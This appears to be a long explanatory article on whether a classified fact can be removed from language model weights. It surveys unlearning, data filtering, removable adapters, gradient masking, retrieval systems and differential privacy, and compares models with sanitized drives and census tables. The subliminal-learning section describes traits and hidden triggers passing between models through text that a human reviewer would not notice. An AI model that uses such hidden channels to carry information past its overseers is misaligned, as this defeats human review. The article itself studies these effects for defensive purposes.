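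Outside a family tree, one fact may make another likely without proving it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the fact that it has a summit crater. They applied unlearning methods to 200 facts in each of two models, then collected related facts that the models still seemed to retain. Another AI model judged how easily someone could infer each removed fact from the related ones.

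Counting such inferences lowered the measured success of unlearning by at least 20 percent in most cases. Some of these drops were small in absolute terms because the scores were already close to zero. But scores also fell where unlearning had seemed to work fairly well. In one test with NPO on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the score fell from 0.69 out of 1 to 0.585. Wei and colleagues also found that facts a model was unsure of could still help someone infer the answer.

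An engineer only has to remove enough supporting facts to break each route to the secret. In the alloy example, one route uses the 80 percent rule and the limit for brackets, and another uses the two strength measurements. Removing the bracket limit and one strength measurement breaks both routes and keeps the 80 percent rule, which applies to every metal the laboratory uses.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) developed a method that searches a model for such routes and then chooses the set of facts to remove that breaks them all with the lowest total penalty. A fact's penalty is higher if the model is more confident of it. They tested the method on two recent models, using 100 facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 31B when they used NPO and also trained the model on material it should retain.

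| Facts removed | How thoroughly unlearning broke the known routes (0 to 1) | Answers about nearby facts that stayed the same | Score on a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 81.4% |
| Only the 100 target facts | 0.387 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| The targets and the cheapest set of supporting facts | 0.583 | 84.4% | 74.4% |
| The targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6% | 66.2% |

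Removing all the supporting facts broke nearly every known route, but it also changed about four-fifths of the model's answers about nearby facts. With gradient ascent or NPO and no training on retained material, the same removal gave a perfect score of 1 in the first column and zero in the other two, so the model was useless. The other model, Qwen3.5-27B, did better. With gradient ascent, removing the minimal set scored 0.926 for broken routes and left 74.5 percent of answers about nearby facts unchanged.

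These scores cover only the routes the researchers knew about. Their search of Gemma found 1,376 valid routes, but a separate list built from the novels contained 2,794. The method also became less effective as the number of target facts grew. In Qwen, the average score for broken routes fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with 200, and a weapons archive would contain many more than 200.

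*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists six kinds of reasoning that can lead back to a removed fact, including using another name for the same thing, ruling out the alternatives, and working backwards from an outcome that did not happen. A model might no longer connect the alloy with 412 °C but still give the failure temperature of "sample 17", which was made of that alloy. It might also match four of five alloys in a list to four of five temperatures, leaving only one for the fifth. An engineer who had removed every route through the bracket limit could easily miss these.

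### Could weights be "born secret"?

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton University blog post, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model could contain Restricted Data even if nobody trained it on a classified document. The Atomic Energy Act treats certain nuclear weapons information as classified from the moment it comes into existence, whoever produces it, a doctrine known as "born secret". If training encodes such information in an open-weight model and the public can retrieve it, the model might be classified from that moment too. A hosted model might not be classified if its provider could reliably block the dangerous answers, and perhaps only those answers would be born secret.

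Zhang and Henderson rely partly on the *Progressive* case, which they acknowledge is not binding. They also suggest that only the weights responsible for the nuclear information might be classified, but nobody can separate those weights from the others.

The procedure in Part 1045 is less automatic than the doctrine's name suggests. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified until the Director of the Office of Classification decides. The Director can't classify it if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. If a private company generates the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make the decision, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice. At least under these rules, a company's model would therefore become Restricted Data only if someone in government acted.

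The government had classified the number 412 before training began, so the laboratory does not need the born-secret doctrine to know its status. The doctrine matters more for secrets that no document contains. Suppose the model combined the archive with public chemistry and correctly predicted the failure temperature of a new, untested alloy. That prediction might also be Restricted Data, but an engineer could not put it in a forget set because nobody would know it existed.

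A more basic objection is that a capable model might derive nuclear secrets from public science alone. Zhang and Henderson point to John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using public information. They report that the government classified his work. They expected the legal problem to grow as models approached the ability of such a student. The best models have since passed that level. Part 1045 presumes that basic physics, chemistry, engineering and materials science are unclassified, so much of the starting material will stay public. If a model can derive a secret from that material, removing what it learned from a classified archive will not protect the secret.

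A reference model trained only on public science would show when this objection applies. If that model produced 412 as readily as the laboratory's cleansed model, the archive would have added nothing to the risk from that number.

The objection does not apply to every secret. No one can work out from physics where the United States once kept its nuclear weapons, how many it has, or which of several workable designs it chose. The alloy is a mixed case. Someone who knows its composition might calculate the failure temperature, or make a sample and measure it. Without the composition, general knowledge of metals gives only a range of plausible values, and it isn't enough to work out that the laboratory chose this alloy.

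Zhang and Henderson question whether restricting information is still the right approach for secrets that a model can derive, and suggest that governments may need to intervene at later steps. Phillips drew a similar lesson from his own design and called for stronger safeguards on plutonium. The Energy Department would also have to reconsider whether the information should stay secret. If ordinary public models could all work out that the alloy fails at 412 °C, the department would have a good reason to declassify the number, and the laboratory would no longer need to remove it from the weights.

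## Is it safer to keep the secret out than to take it out?

Keeping a secret out of a model is safer than taking it out afterwards, as long as someone can find every text that reveals it before training begins. The Department of Energy rules in Part 1045 recommend this approach for documents. An agency that wants to give the public as much information as possible, or to make documents easier to handle, should put the Restricted Data in a separate classified addendum. In the alloy report, the number 412 would appear only in an addendum that stays in the vault. An official would still have to review the main text before its release, because it could reveal the number indirectly, but there would be no gap to measure and no deleted words to recover.

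Engineers can keep secrets out of a released model in several ways, which differ in how certain the separation is and how much of the archive's value reaches the public.

### Publishing an earlier version

Engineers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. If the laboratory still has the checkpoint from just before the first secret document, it can publish that one. As long as none of the earlier training text revealed the number 412, those weights can't depend on it, so they meet Deeb and Roger's definition of removal exactly. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to remove the effects of unwanted data, classes retraining without the data as a deterministic guarantee and unlearning as probabilistic, since unlearning at best makes a remaining effect unlikely or very small.

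The value of an earlier checkpoint depends on the order of training. If the laboratory started from a public model and fine-tuned it only on the archive, the last clean checkpoint is the public model, which everyone already has. Suppose instead that it also trained on 9,600 unclassified papers about other subjects, mixed at random with the 401 documents on the alloy. The average number of harmless papers before the first alloy document would be

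9,600 / (401 + 1) ≈ 24

so the checkpoint would have gained almost nothing. If the laboratory left the alloy documents until last, the checkpoint would include what the model learned from all 9,600 papers.

Achille and colleagues point out that developers often don't know in advance which data they will have to remove. A weapons laboratory has an advantage because its secret documents are already marked. But training on them last may make the laboratory's own model worse. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Beyond Data Filtering* that models may learn less from material added at the end than from material present throughout.

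If the laboratory has no suitable checkpoint, it can discard the weights and train again on only the documents it is willing to reveal. This gives the same guarantee, but it can be prohibitively expensive for a large model. Achille and colleagues also warn that a retrained model can behave differently enough to disrupt software that relies on it, even if the training data has not changed.

### Filtering the training text

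A developer who trains a new model can first remove the unwanted text from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this with text on hazardous biology, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Their filter searched every document for a list of technical terms and sent any document with at least two of them to a small language model, which judged whether the content was hazardous. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every document that the word search had flagged, between 8 and 10 percent of the total. The two-step filter used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

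The filtered models did about as well as guessing on hazardous-biology questions when they could not compare the possible answers, and they showed no visible loss of general knowledge. They withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that O'Brien and colleagues had removed, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the hazardous knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

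Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. This hardly matters for the alloy's failure temperature, since a user who can type 412 into the prompt already has the secret. It matters more when someone has a leaked document they can't understand, because a model that never saw the document in training could still explain it. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal vectors for unwanted text, made the models worse at using the summaries. But no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

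A filter can act on individual tokens rather than whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used this approach to try to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving related biology. Software marked the medical tokens in the training text. The researchers then either replaced each marked token with a placeholder, much like a black bar, or left it visible but excluded it from the loss, so the model was not trained to predict it.

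The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Placeholders made the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents made it only as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The researchers also fine-tuned the largest models on medical text to compare filtering with the unlearning method RMU. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model.

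These results are impressive for a broad subject but less reassuring for a single number. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' filter can find 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but then only 44 percent of what it flags is hazardous. At that rate, a filter would miss about eight of the 401 alloy documents. Those eight would teach a model little metallurgy, but one of them could state the failure temperature. Even brief passages in otherwise unrelated text can matter, since Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short quotations in English documents.

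The laboratory could avoid relying on a classifier by training only on documents that officials have already redacted and cleared. The model would then learn from text that anyone may read, and any secrets left in that text would be ones the reviewers had missed. The model might still combine clues from several documents, but the public would have the same documents and could train a similar model, so publishing the weights would save readers work without giving them new information.

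The obstacle is the number of documents to review. Los Alamos has accumulated millions of documents on weapons over eight decades. In *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026), Tiffany Clendenin, who manages a project to make them searchable, says one person would need about 2,000 years just to catalogue and index them. Line-by-line review would presumably take longer. A small team could realistically review the 401 documents on the alloy, which total about 16,000 pages.

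### Confining secrets to weights that can be dropped

An engineer can also let a model learn the secrets, but only in weights that are easy to remove. The simplest way is to leave the original weights alone and store the effect of fine-tuning in a separate file. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method, does this for each table of weights W₀ by adding the product of two much smaller tables, B and A:

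W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here r is the rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength of the addition. Training changes only B and A. If W₀ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.2 percent as many.

The file with B and A, which engineers call an adapter, works like a classified addendum. The laboratory can keep it in the vault and publish W₀, which the secret documents never changed. But if W₀ is already a public model, the laboratory again has nothing new to publish. To have something new, it would first have to train the main weights on its unclassified papers, then train the adapter on the classified material. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, warn that adapters may also be too small to learn very large amounts of text.

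Larger modules can hold more. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), each owner of private data receives a public model, freezes it, and trains an extra set of feed-forward layers next to it. The modules later go into one model, where a component called a router selects which of them process each token. Combined models with up to 37 billion weights scored 41 percent higher on average than the public model across 31 tests. Dropping a module removes the influence of its data, because no other part of the model trained on that data.

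This guarantee is weaker if the owners take the optional step of adjusting the router after joining the modules, using public texts that resemble their private ones. The adjustment is made with the secret module in place and changes numbers that all the modules share, so the laboratory would have to skip the step or repeat it without the secret module. Chandler, the weapons laboratories' prototype, has no such modules, and nobody can later remove one laboratory's contribution from its averaged weights.

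Gradient routing separates the material within one training run. Before training, engineers reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, the software computes corrections for every weight but does not apply them all. The usual training rule becomes

new w = old w − η × m × ∂L/∂w

where m is 0 if the text carries a "secret" label and w lies outside the reserved part, and 1 otherwise. When the text has a "harmless" label, the software switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without it. Text with neither label trains everything as usual. At the end, the engineers set the reserved weights to zero.

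The method can tolerate missing labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention components and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as a normal model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, which gives a leak of

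965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7 percent

Ordinary filtering would have left all 144 million tokens in the training text, a leak of 100 percent. The difference probably arises because the reserved weights soon specialize in Spanish, so even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights. The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

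| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Gradient masking matched the strict filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. It took 5 to 6 percent more computing than normal training to reach the same general ability. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which may not reflect what a user could get out of them.

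A more basic problem for secrets is that even a small leak can contain the whole secret. A leak of 0.7 percent is small for a language, but its 965,000 tokens would fill about 1,900 pages at 500 tokens a page, and the alloy's failure temperature takes up one line. Even perfect labels for the secret text would not give an exact guarantee, because text with neither label trains the ordinary weights while the reserved ones are switched on. What the reserved weights have learned can therefore influence the ordinary weights indirectly.

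Roland and colleagues developed a related method, GRAM, which adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. They trained models with up to 5 billion weights. In one experiment, on a model with 800 million weights, the sensitive subjects included nuclear physics, represented by papers from the Energy Department's research repository. Switching off a subject's modules worked about as well as leaving that subject out of training. One training run could also replace five separately filtered models, which together would have taken five times as much computation to train.

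GRAM is designed to control who can use an ability, and it would be a poor way to protect a secret. In the nuclear physics experiment, each batch of sensitive text had a 50 percent chance of also changing the shared weights, which are the ones the laboratory would publish.

### Leaving secrets in the archive

The laboratory can also give its model access to secret documents without training on them. Los Alamos does this with Terrier, the search project that Clendenin manages. According to Bartman, Terrier lets researchers on the laboratory's classified network search more than two million documents through a chat window. The software looks for documents relevant to a question and bases its reply on them. The slides in *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI* (Ham, 2026) add that the replies link to the documents they use and that the team can easily replace the language model.

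When Terrier's software adds a document to the system, it assigns the document to groups of people with a need to know. Two researchers can therefore ask the same question and get answers from different documents. A model trained on the whole archive can't restrict what each user can learn as reliably, because everyone uses the same weights.

Deleting a secret is also still a matter of record-keeping, although the team would have to check more than the original document. Terrier uses language models to write summaries and extract keywords, so a summary of the alloy report could contain the number 412.

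O'Brien and colleagues found that a model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about documents in its prompt. This is an advantage here, because a provider could give everyone the same model but give only trusted users a database of sensitive material.

The laboratory gives up what a model might learn from the archive as a whole. Terrier can find the paper that reports how an alloy cracked, but a search that returns a handful of papers may miss a pattern spread over 400 of them. Ham also lists preventing invented answers among the project's challenges. The links help because a researcher can check a reply against its source. The public gains nothing from such a system unless the laboratory builds another with cleared documents.

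### Publishing text instead of weights

A laboratory could train a model on everything, keep the model in the vault, and publish only what it writes. An official can review a 20-page summary of the alloy's corrosion resistance like any other report, without knowing anything about neural networks.

This works for a modest number of pages. To match the 2 billion tokens that the Sandia team used for fine-tuning, officials would have to review about 4 million pages, at 500 tokens a page. At a page a minute, one reader working around the clock would need more than seven years. Readers also can't use a summary to answer questions that its author did not anticipate.

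Model-written text can carry information that a reviewer would not notice even after reading every line. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another model through text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune another copy of the model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without mentioning cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says cats.

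Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same weights, but not when they started from independent ones. Their theoretical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any text also tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction.

Later results on unrelated models conflict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen families in either direction. For example, students from the Qwen family named cats 2.0 percent of the time before training on OLMo's numbers and 1.2 percent after. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. They trained thousands of students with varying settings and compared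 them with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. Every row of the table except the last covers small models from the Pythia family.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
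| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The training method also matters, although researchers disagree about how. Nief and colleagues found the effect only when they trained a LoRA adapter of a suitable size, not when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it with full fine-tuning as well, in a much smaller model.

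Nief and colleagues also found that the student usually had to receive the same introductory instructions during training and testing. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. Training raised this to as much as 50.4 percent when the model was tested with the instructions used in training, but only to about 13 percent when it was tested without them.

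Software may be able to detect part of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. The random lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. A program that counts numbers could detect a skew in their frequencies that a person reading the lists would probably miss.

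Outsiders could meet the most important condition fairly easily if the laboratory fine-tuned a public model, because anyone could download the same starting weights and train them on the laboratory's published text. But these experiments transferred preferences, such as a liking for wolves, which may affect a model's choices in all kinds of text. The failure temperature of one alloy probably has little effect on what a model writes about anything else. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that much of the earlier research can't distinguish a transferred preference from mere familiarity with the animal. It also cites studies in which abilities and hidden triggers passed between models, so the effect is not limited to favourite animals.

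Publishing the model's probabilities along with its text would be riskier, because probabilities can leak withheld information in a way that plain text does not. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, taught small networks random answers to random inputs, so there was no pattern to infer the answers from. They then trained a second network on the first one's probabilities for some of the inputs and tested it on the others. In one example with three possible answers, it got about 50 percent right, compared with about 30 percent for a network trained on the answers alone. In some other cases, it recovered every withheld answer.

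### Which option comes closest to a sanitized document?

Each way of keeping the secret out gives the public something different:

| Option | What the public gets | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | A model that has not seen the secrets | Everything the model learned afterwards |
| Filtered or redacted training text | A newly trained model | Harmless text removed by mistake, and the cost of another training run |
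| Removable weights | The model without its secret part | Harmless knowledge stored in that part |
| Searchable archive | Nothing, unless officials clear documents for a public version | Patterns that a model could learn from the whole archive |
| Reviewed text | Ordinary documents | The ability to ask new questions |

Reviewed text fits the redaction analogy best because it is a document. An official can cut a sentence from it, and a colleague can check the result. The remaining risk arises mainly when someone trains another model on a large amount of such text. Nobody is known to have extracted a secret like the alloy's failure temperature that way.

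If the laboratory wants to publish weights, the nearest equivalent to redaction is to train a model only on cleared documents. The official's decision then rests on pages that somebody has read. If a page turns out to contain the secret, the laboratory can identify the page and retrain without it, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

An adapter or a separately trained module is closer to the classified addendum, and it lets the laboratory keep using the complete model in private. The separation is exact only if the secret documents never change the published weights, even indirectly. LoRA and the basic version of FlexOlmo meet that condition, but selective gradient masking and GRAM do not.

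In the alloy example, the laboratory could train the main weights on redacted versions of the 401 documents and keep private an adapter trained on the originals. The public would get a model trained on whatever the cleared pages contain about the alloy's density and corrosion resistance, but not on the metallurgy in pages that officials could not clear, which may be what other researchers wanted most.

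## Is there a better comparison than a document?

No comparison fits weights better than a document in every respect, but some illustrate features of weights that a redacted page doesn't. A used drive can hold data that its owner can't see, and a retired weapons scientist has an understanding of the subject that nobody can remove. The closest match is a set of published statistics, because each statistic, like each weight, depends on many records. Statisticians can also limit mathematically what the statistics reveal about any one record, but this method protects a secret poorly when hundreds of documents reveal it.

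### A used drive

Before an agency sells or recycles an old computer, it has to deal with the data on the drive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this media sanitization. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, define it as a process that makes access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. NIST issued the latest revision in September 2025. The public draft from that July describes three methods:

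| Method | Whom it should stop | The drive afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Someone who uses only the drive's normal interface | Usable |
| Purge | Someone with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Potentially reusable |
| Destroy | Someone with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Unusable |

Clearing usually means overwriting the drive with harmless data, which can miss some of the old data. In one example from the draft, a drive holds 1,024 gigabytes, but only 900 are available to the user and the rest are reserved. Sensitive data may be anywhere on the drive, including parts the user can't overwrite. Purging can use commands built into the drive that reach those parts too.

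NIST's definition includes a level of effort, which the rules for declassifying documents lack. By this standard, an unlearned model that doesn't output 412 °C in ordinary use but does after a little fine-tuning would count as "cleared" at most. For the model to count as "purged", the figure would have to be unrecoverable by any laboratory technique, including relearning and inspection of the model's internal vectors.

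Unlearning also resembles partial sanitization, in which the owner erases some of the data on a drive and keeps the rest. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer to sanitize the whole device whenever possible, because it is hard to verify that sensitive data did not spill into other areas. They also note that a new kind of medium may not yet have an effective sanitization procedure, in which case the owner may have to destroy the medium.

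The rules for classified drives are stricter. NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) defines sanitization as removal that prevents recovery by "any known technique or analysis". The agency's staff and contractors must break flash drives into tiny particles or burn them at more than 500 °C before an official can declare the remains unclassified. STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), a copy of a Pentagon security checklist, also rules out declassifying a drive by overwriting it. The price of a new drive is very small compared with the damage from a leaked secret, so officials have little reason to argue over whether a doubtful drive is clean.

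Even so, a drive is much easier to clean than a model. Its storage cells, including the reserve cells, have addresses, and engineers know what an erased cell looks like. After purging a drive, the owner can normally rely on the tool's report that it finished without errors. Chandramouli and Hibbard consider a detailed search of the contents unnecessary unless the organization requires one. A model doesn't store the failure temperature in a separate place and has no known erased state, so a report that an unlearning program finished would not show that the number is gone.

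A drive still works after it has been erased, but a model with every weight set to zero can't do anything. If the laboratory followed the advice to sanitize the whole device, it would have no model left to release.

One way of purging drives has a close equivalent for weights. A drive can encrypt all data before storing it, so the owner can later make the data unreadable by erasing only the key, which takes a fraction of a second. Some drives use different keys for different sections, so the owner can erase one section and keep the others. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against this method if the drive held sensitive data before anyone turned the encryption on. Similarly, adapters and other removable modules make a secret easy to remove only if the laboratory confined it to them from the start.

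### A person who knows secrets

A weapons scientist who retires still knows that the alloy fails at 412 °C. The government relies on duties that continue after the job ends, rather than trying to erase the scientist's memory. People with access to classified information sign agreements not to disclose it, and breaking them can be a crime. Many must also submit their writing for review before publishing it.

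The US Supreme Court enforced such a duty in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency officer, had promised to let the agency review his writing before publication, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book revealed no classified information. The Court still made Snepp give up the profits because he had broken his promise.

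This comparison explains why removing a single fact may achieve little. Like a model trained on the 400 papers, a scientist who forgot the number could still estimate it from how the alloy weakens with heat. Nobody could separate that understanding from the scientist's general knowledge of metals. The government controls what a person discloses rather than what they know, and the laboratory would do the same with the model if it published only reviewed text.

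Comparing a model to a scientist bound by legal duties fails once the weights are public. Legal duties work because the scientist can understand them and wants to avoid punishment. The nearest equivalent in a model is a trained refusal, which someone who has the weights can undo.

A person also can't answer nearly as many questions as a model. At one question a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a scientist would need more than eight years to answer a million. Someone running 100 copies of a model, each answering one question a second, would need less than three hours. The scientist would also remember earlier questions and might notice what the questioner was after. Someone with a copy of the model can avoid this by starting a new conversation.

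A scientist usually knows only the part of the archive that their job required, whereas a model trained on the whole archive may have learned something from every part of it.

### Statistics that reveal the records behind them

Statistical agencies publish totals and averages so that readers can learn about a population without learning anyone's personal details, but enough of these figures together can reveal the details. Suppose that a block has three residents, two of them women and two of them white, and that an agency publishes three averages:

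- the average age of all three residents is 40;
- the average age of the two women is 30;
- the average age of the two white residents is 50.

All three ages add up to 120 and the women's add up to 60, so the man is 60. The white residents' ages add up to 100, so the remaining resident is 20 and must be one of the women. The other woman is therefore 40. Together, the averages are enough to work out everyone's age, although each one covers more than one person.

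The U.S. Census Bureau's *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* tests this on real data. The bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census in 180 sets of tables, most of them for individual blocks. Its researchers used only 34 of those sets to reconstruct records giving each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70 percent of blocks, which had 97 million residents, an attacker with only the published data could verify that every reconstructed record was correct.

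Reconstructed records have no names, so the researchers also tested whether an attacker could identify the people in them. In the perfectly reconstructed blocks, an attacker could correctly infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours.

Different reconstructions that fit the tables can still share some details. According to a U.S. Census Bureau presentation, every possible reconstruction of the 2010 data gives the same blocks and the same voting-age status.

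In September 2017 the bureau announced that it would protect the 2020 census with differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random error to the results. *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023) compares this with two older methods, withholding some figures and swapping details between records. It reports that differential privacy, at the settings used for the 2020 data, defends against the reconstruction attack, though undiscovered attacks might still work. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, the choice was pragmatic, because differential privacy stopped realistic attacks with the least damage to the statistics.

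Critics dispute whether the change was necessary. Some say nobody has documented a real case of someone identifying a person from the published census tables. Others argue that older methods would have prevented the reconstruction if the bureau had applied them properly.

Weights resemble census tables more than they resemble a page. Each weight depends on many documents, and no single weight states a secret. A census official who withholds one revealing table still has to worry about the others, much as an engineer who removes one way of recovering 412 has to worry about the rest. The bureau solved this by changing how it calculated the published figures, which suggests protecting a secret during training rather than afterwards.

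However, census tables have labels, so an attacker knows what each figure measures and can write an equation for it. Nobody can write equally useful equations for a model's 70 billion weights. The census attacker can also prove that many reconstructed records are correct, whereas someone who gets a number such as "412" from a model may not know whether it is real.

### Limiting what one document can change

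Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training a model, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare failures.

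Suppose each document in the archive counts as one record and ε is 0.01. Since e^0.01 ≈ 1.01, adding the alloy report to the training data can make any result at most about 1 percent more likely, apart from δ. If an attack would produce the right temperature 5 percent of the time without the report, it can do so at most about 5.05 percent of the time with the report.

This limit covers every attack on the weights, because S can be the set of all weights on which the attack succeeds. It applies whether the holder rounds the weights, fine-tunes them, asks the model a million questions, or uses a technique invented in 20 years. No test of an unlearned model gives a comparable guarantee.

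To train a model this way, engineers usually change the training rule in two steps. If g is the correction that one text calls for across all the weights, software first shortens it if its length exceeds a limit C:

shortened g = g × min(1, C/|g|)

The software then adds up the shortened corrections for a batch of B texts and adds random noise before changing the weights:

new weights = old weights − (η/B) × (sum of shortened corrections + noise)

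The limit stops any one text from having a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect that remains. Larger batches help because they make the noise smaller relative to the corrections that many texts share.

### When 400 documents reveal the same number

The census protects individuals while publishing patterns across many people. In the alloy example, the secret is itself a pattern across 400 papers. If all of them push the weights towards 412, their small effects add up.

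We can find the limit for all 400 papers by removing them one at a time and applying the definition at each step. If we ignore δ, each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, so 400 removals can change it by a factor of up to e^(400ε). If ε is 0.01 for each document, it is 4 for the fact, and removing all 400 papers can change the probability by a factor of up to e⁴, or about 55. The allowance δ also grows, by a factor of about 5,300.

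The table shows what this means for an attacker who, without the papers, would have a 1 in 900 chance of guessing the right three-digit number.

| Documents that reveal the number | ε for the fact | Largest increase in probability | Limit on the attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 times | 0.11% |
| 40 | 0.4 | 1.5 times | 0.17% |
| 400 | 4 | 55 times | 6.1% |
| 800 | 8 | 2,981 times | None |

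The limit of 6.1 percent assumes that the attacker starts with no idea of the answer. If general knowledge of metals already gave the attacker a 2 percent chance of guessing it, a factor of 55 would raise the limit above 100 percent, and the guarantee would offer no protection.

The laboratory could try to restore the original protection by dividing ε by 400, to 0.000025 per document. But if the archive had 10,000 documents, ε for the whole archive would be only 0.25. Any result would be at most about 1.3 times as likely with the archive as without it, so the model could learn almost nothing from the archive.

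Alternatively, the laboratory could count all the documents on the alloy as one record. That would protect the failure temperature, but it would first have to find every document that reveals it, as with data filtering. The model would also have to be nearly the same as one trained without those documents, so the laboratory might as well leave them out.

Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, shows how far current practice is from such strict settings. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a secret in one sequence can make a result up to about 7.4 times as likely. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy of a sequence counts separately. For a sequence that appears seven times, ε rises to 14 and the factor to about 1.2 million. For 400 different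 sequences, ε would be 800, and the formal guarantee would provide no protection.

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. Google found no memorized text when it sampled about a million training sequences. But Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, got the model to reproduce 7.6 percent of a set of often-repeated passages. An ordinary model trained by a similar recipe reproduced 10.9 percent.

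### What the protection costs

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, was then the largest open-weight model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Sinha and McKenna judged it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had it write encyclopedia articles and used another AI model to check the statements in them. The table's first three rows are Google's results, and the last is from the 2026 paper.

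| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, ordinary training | GPT-2 (2019), 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct statements in articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

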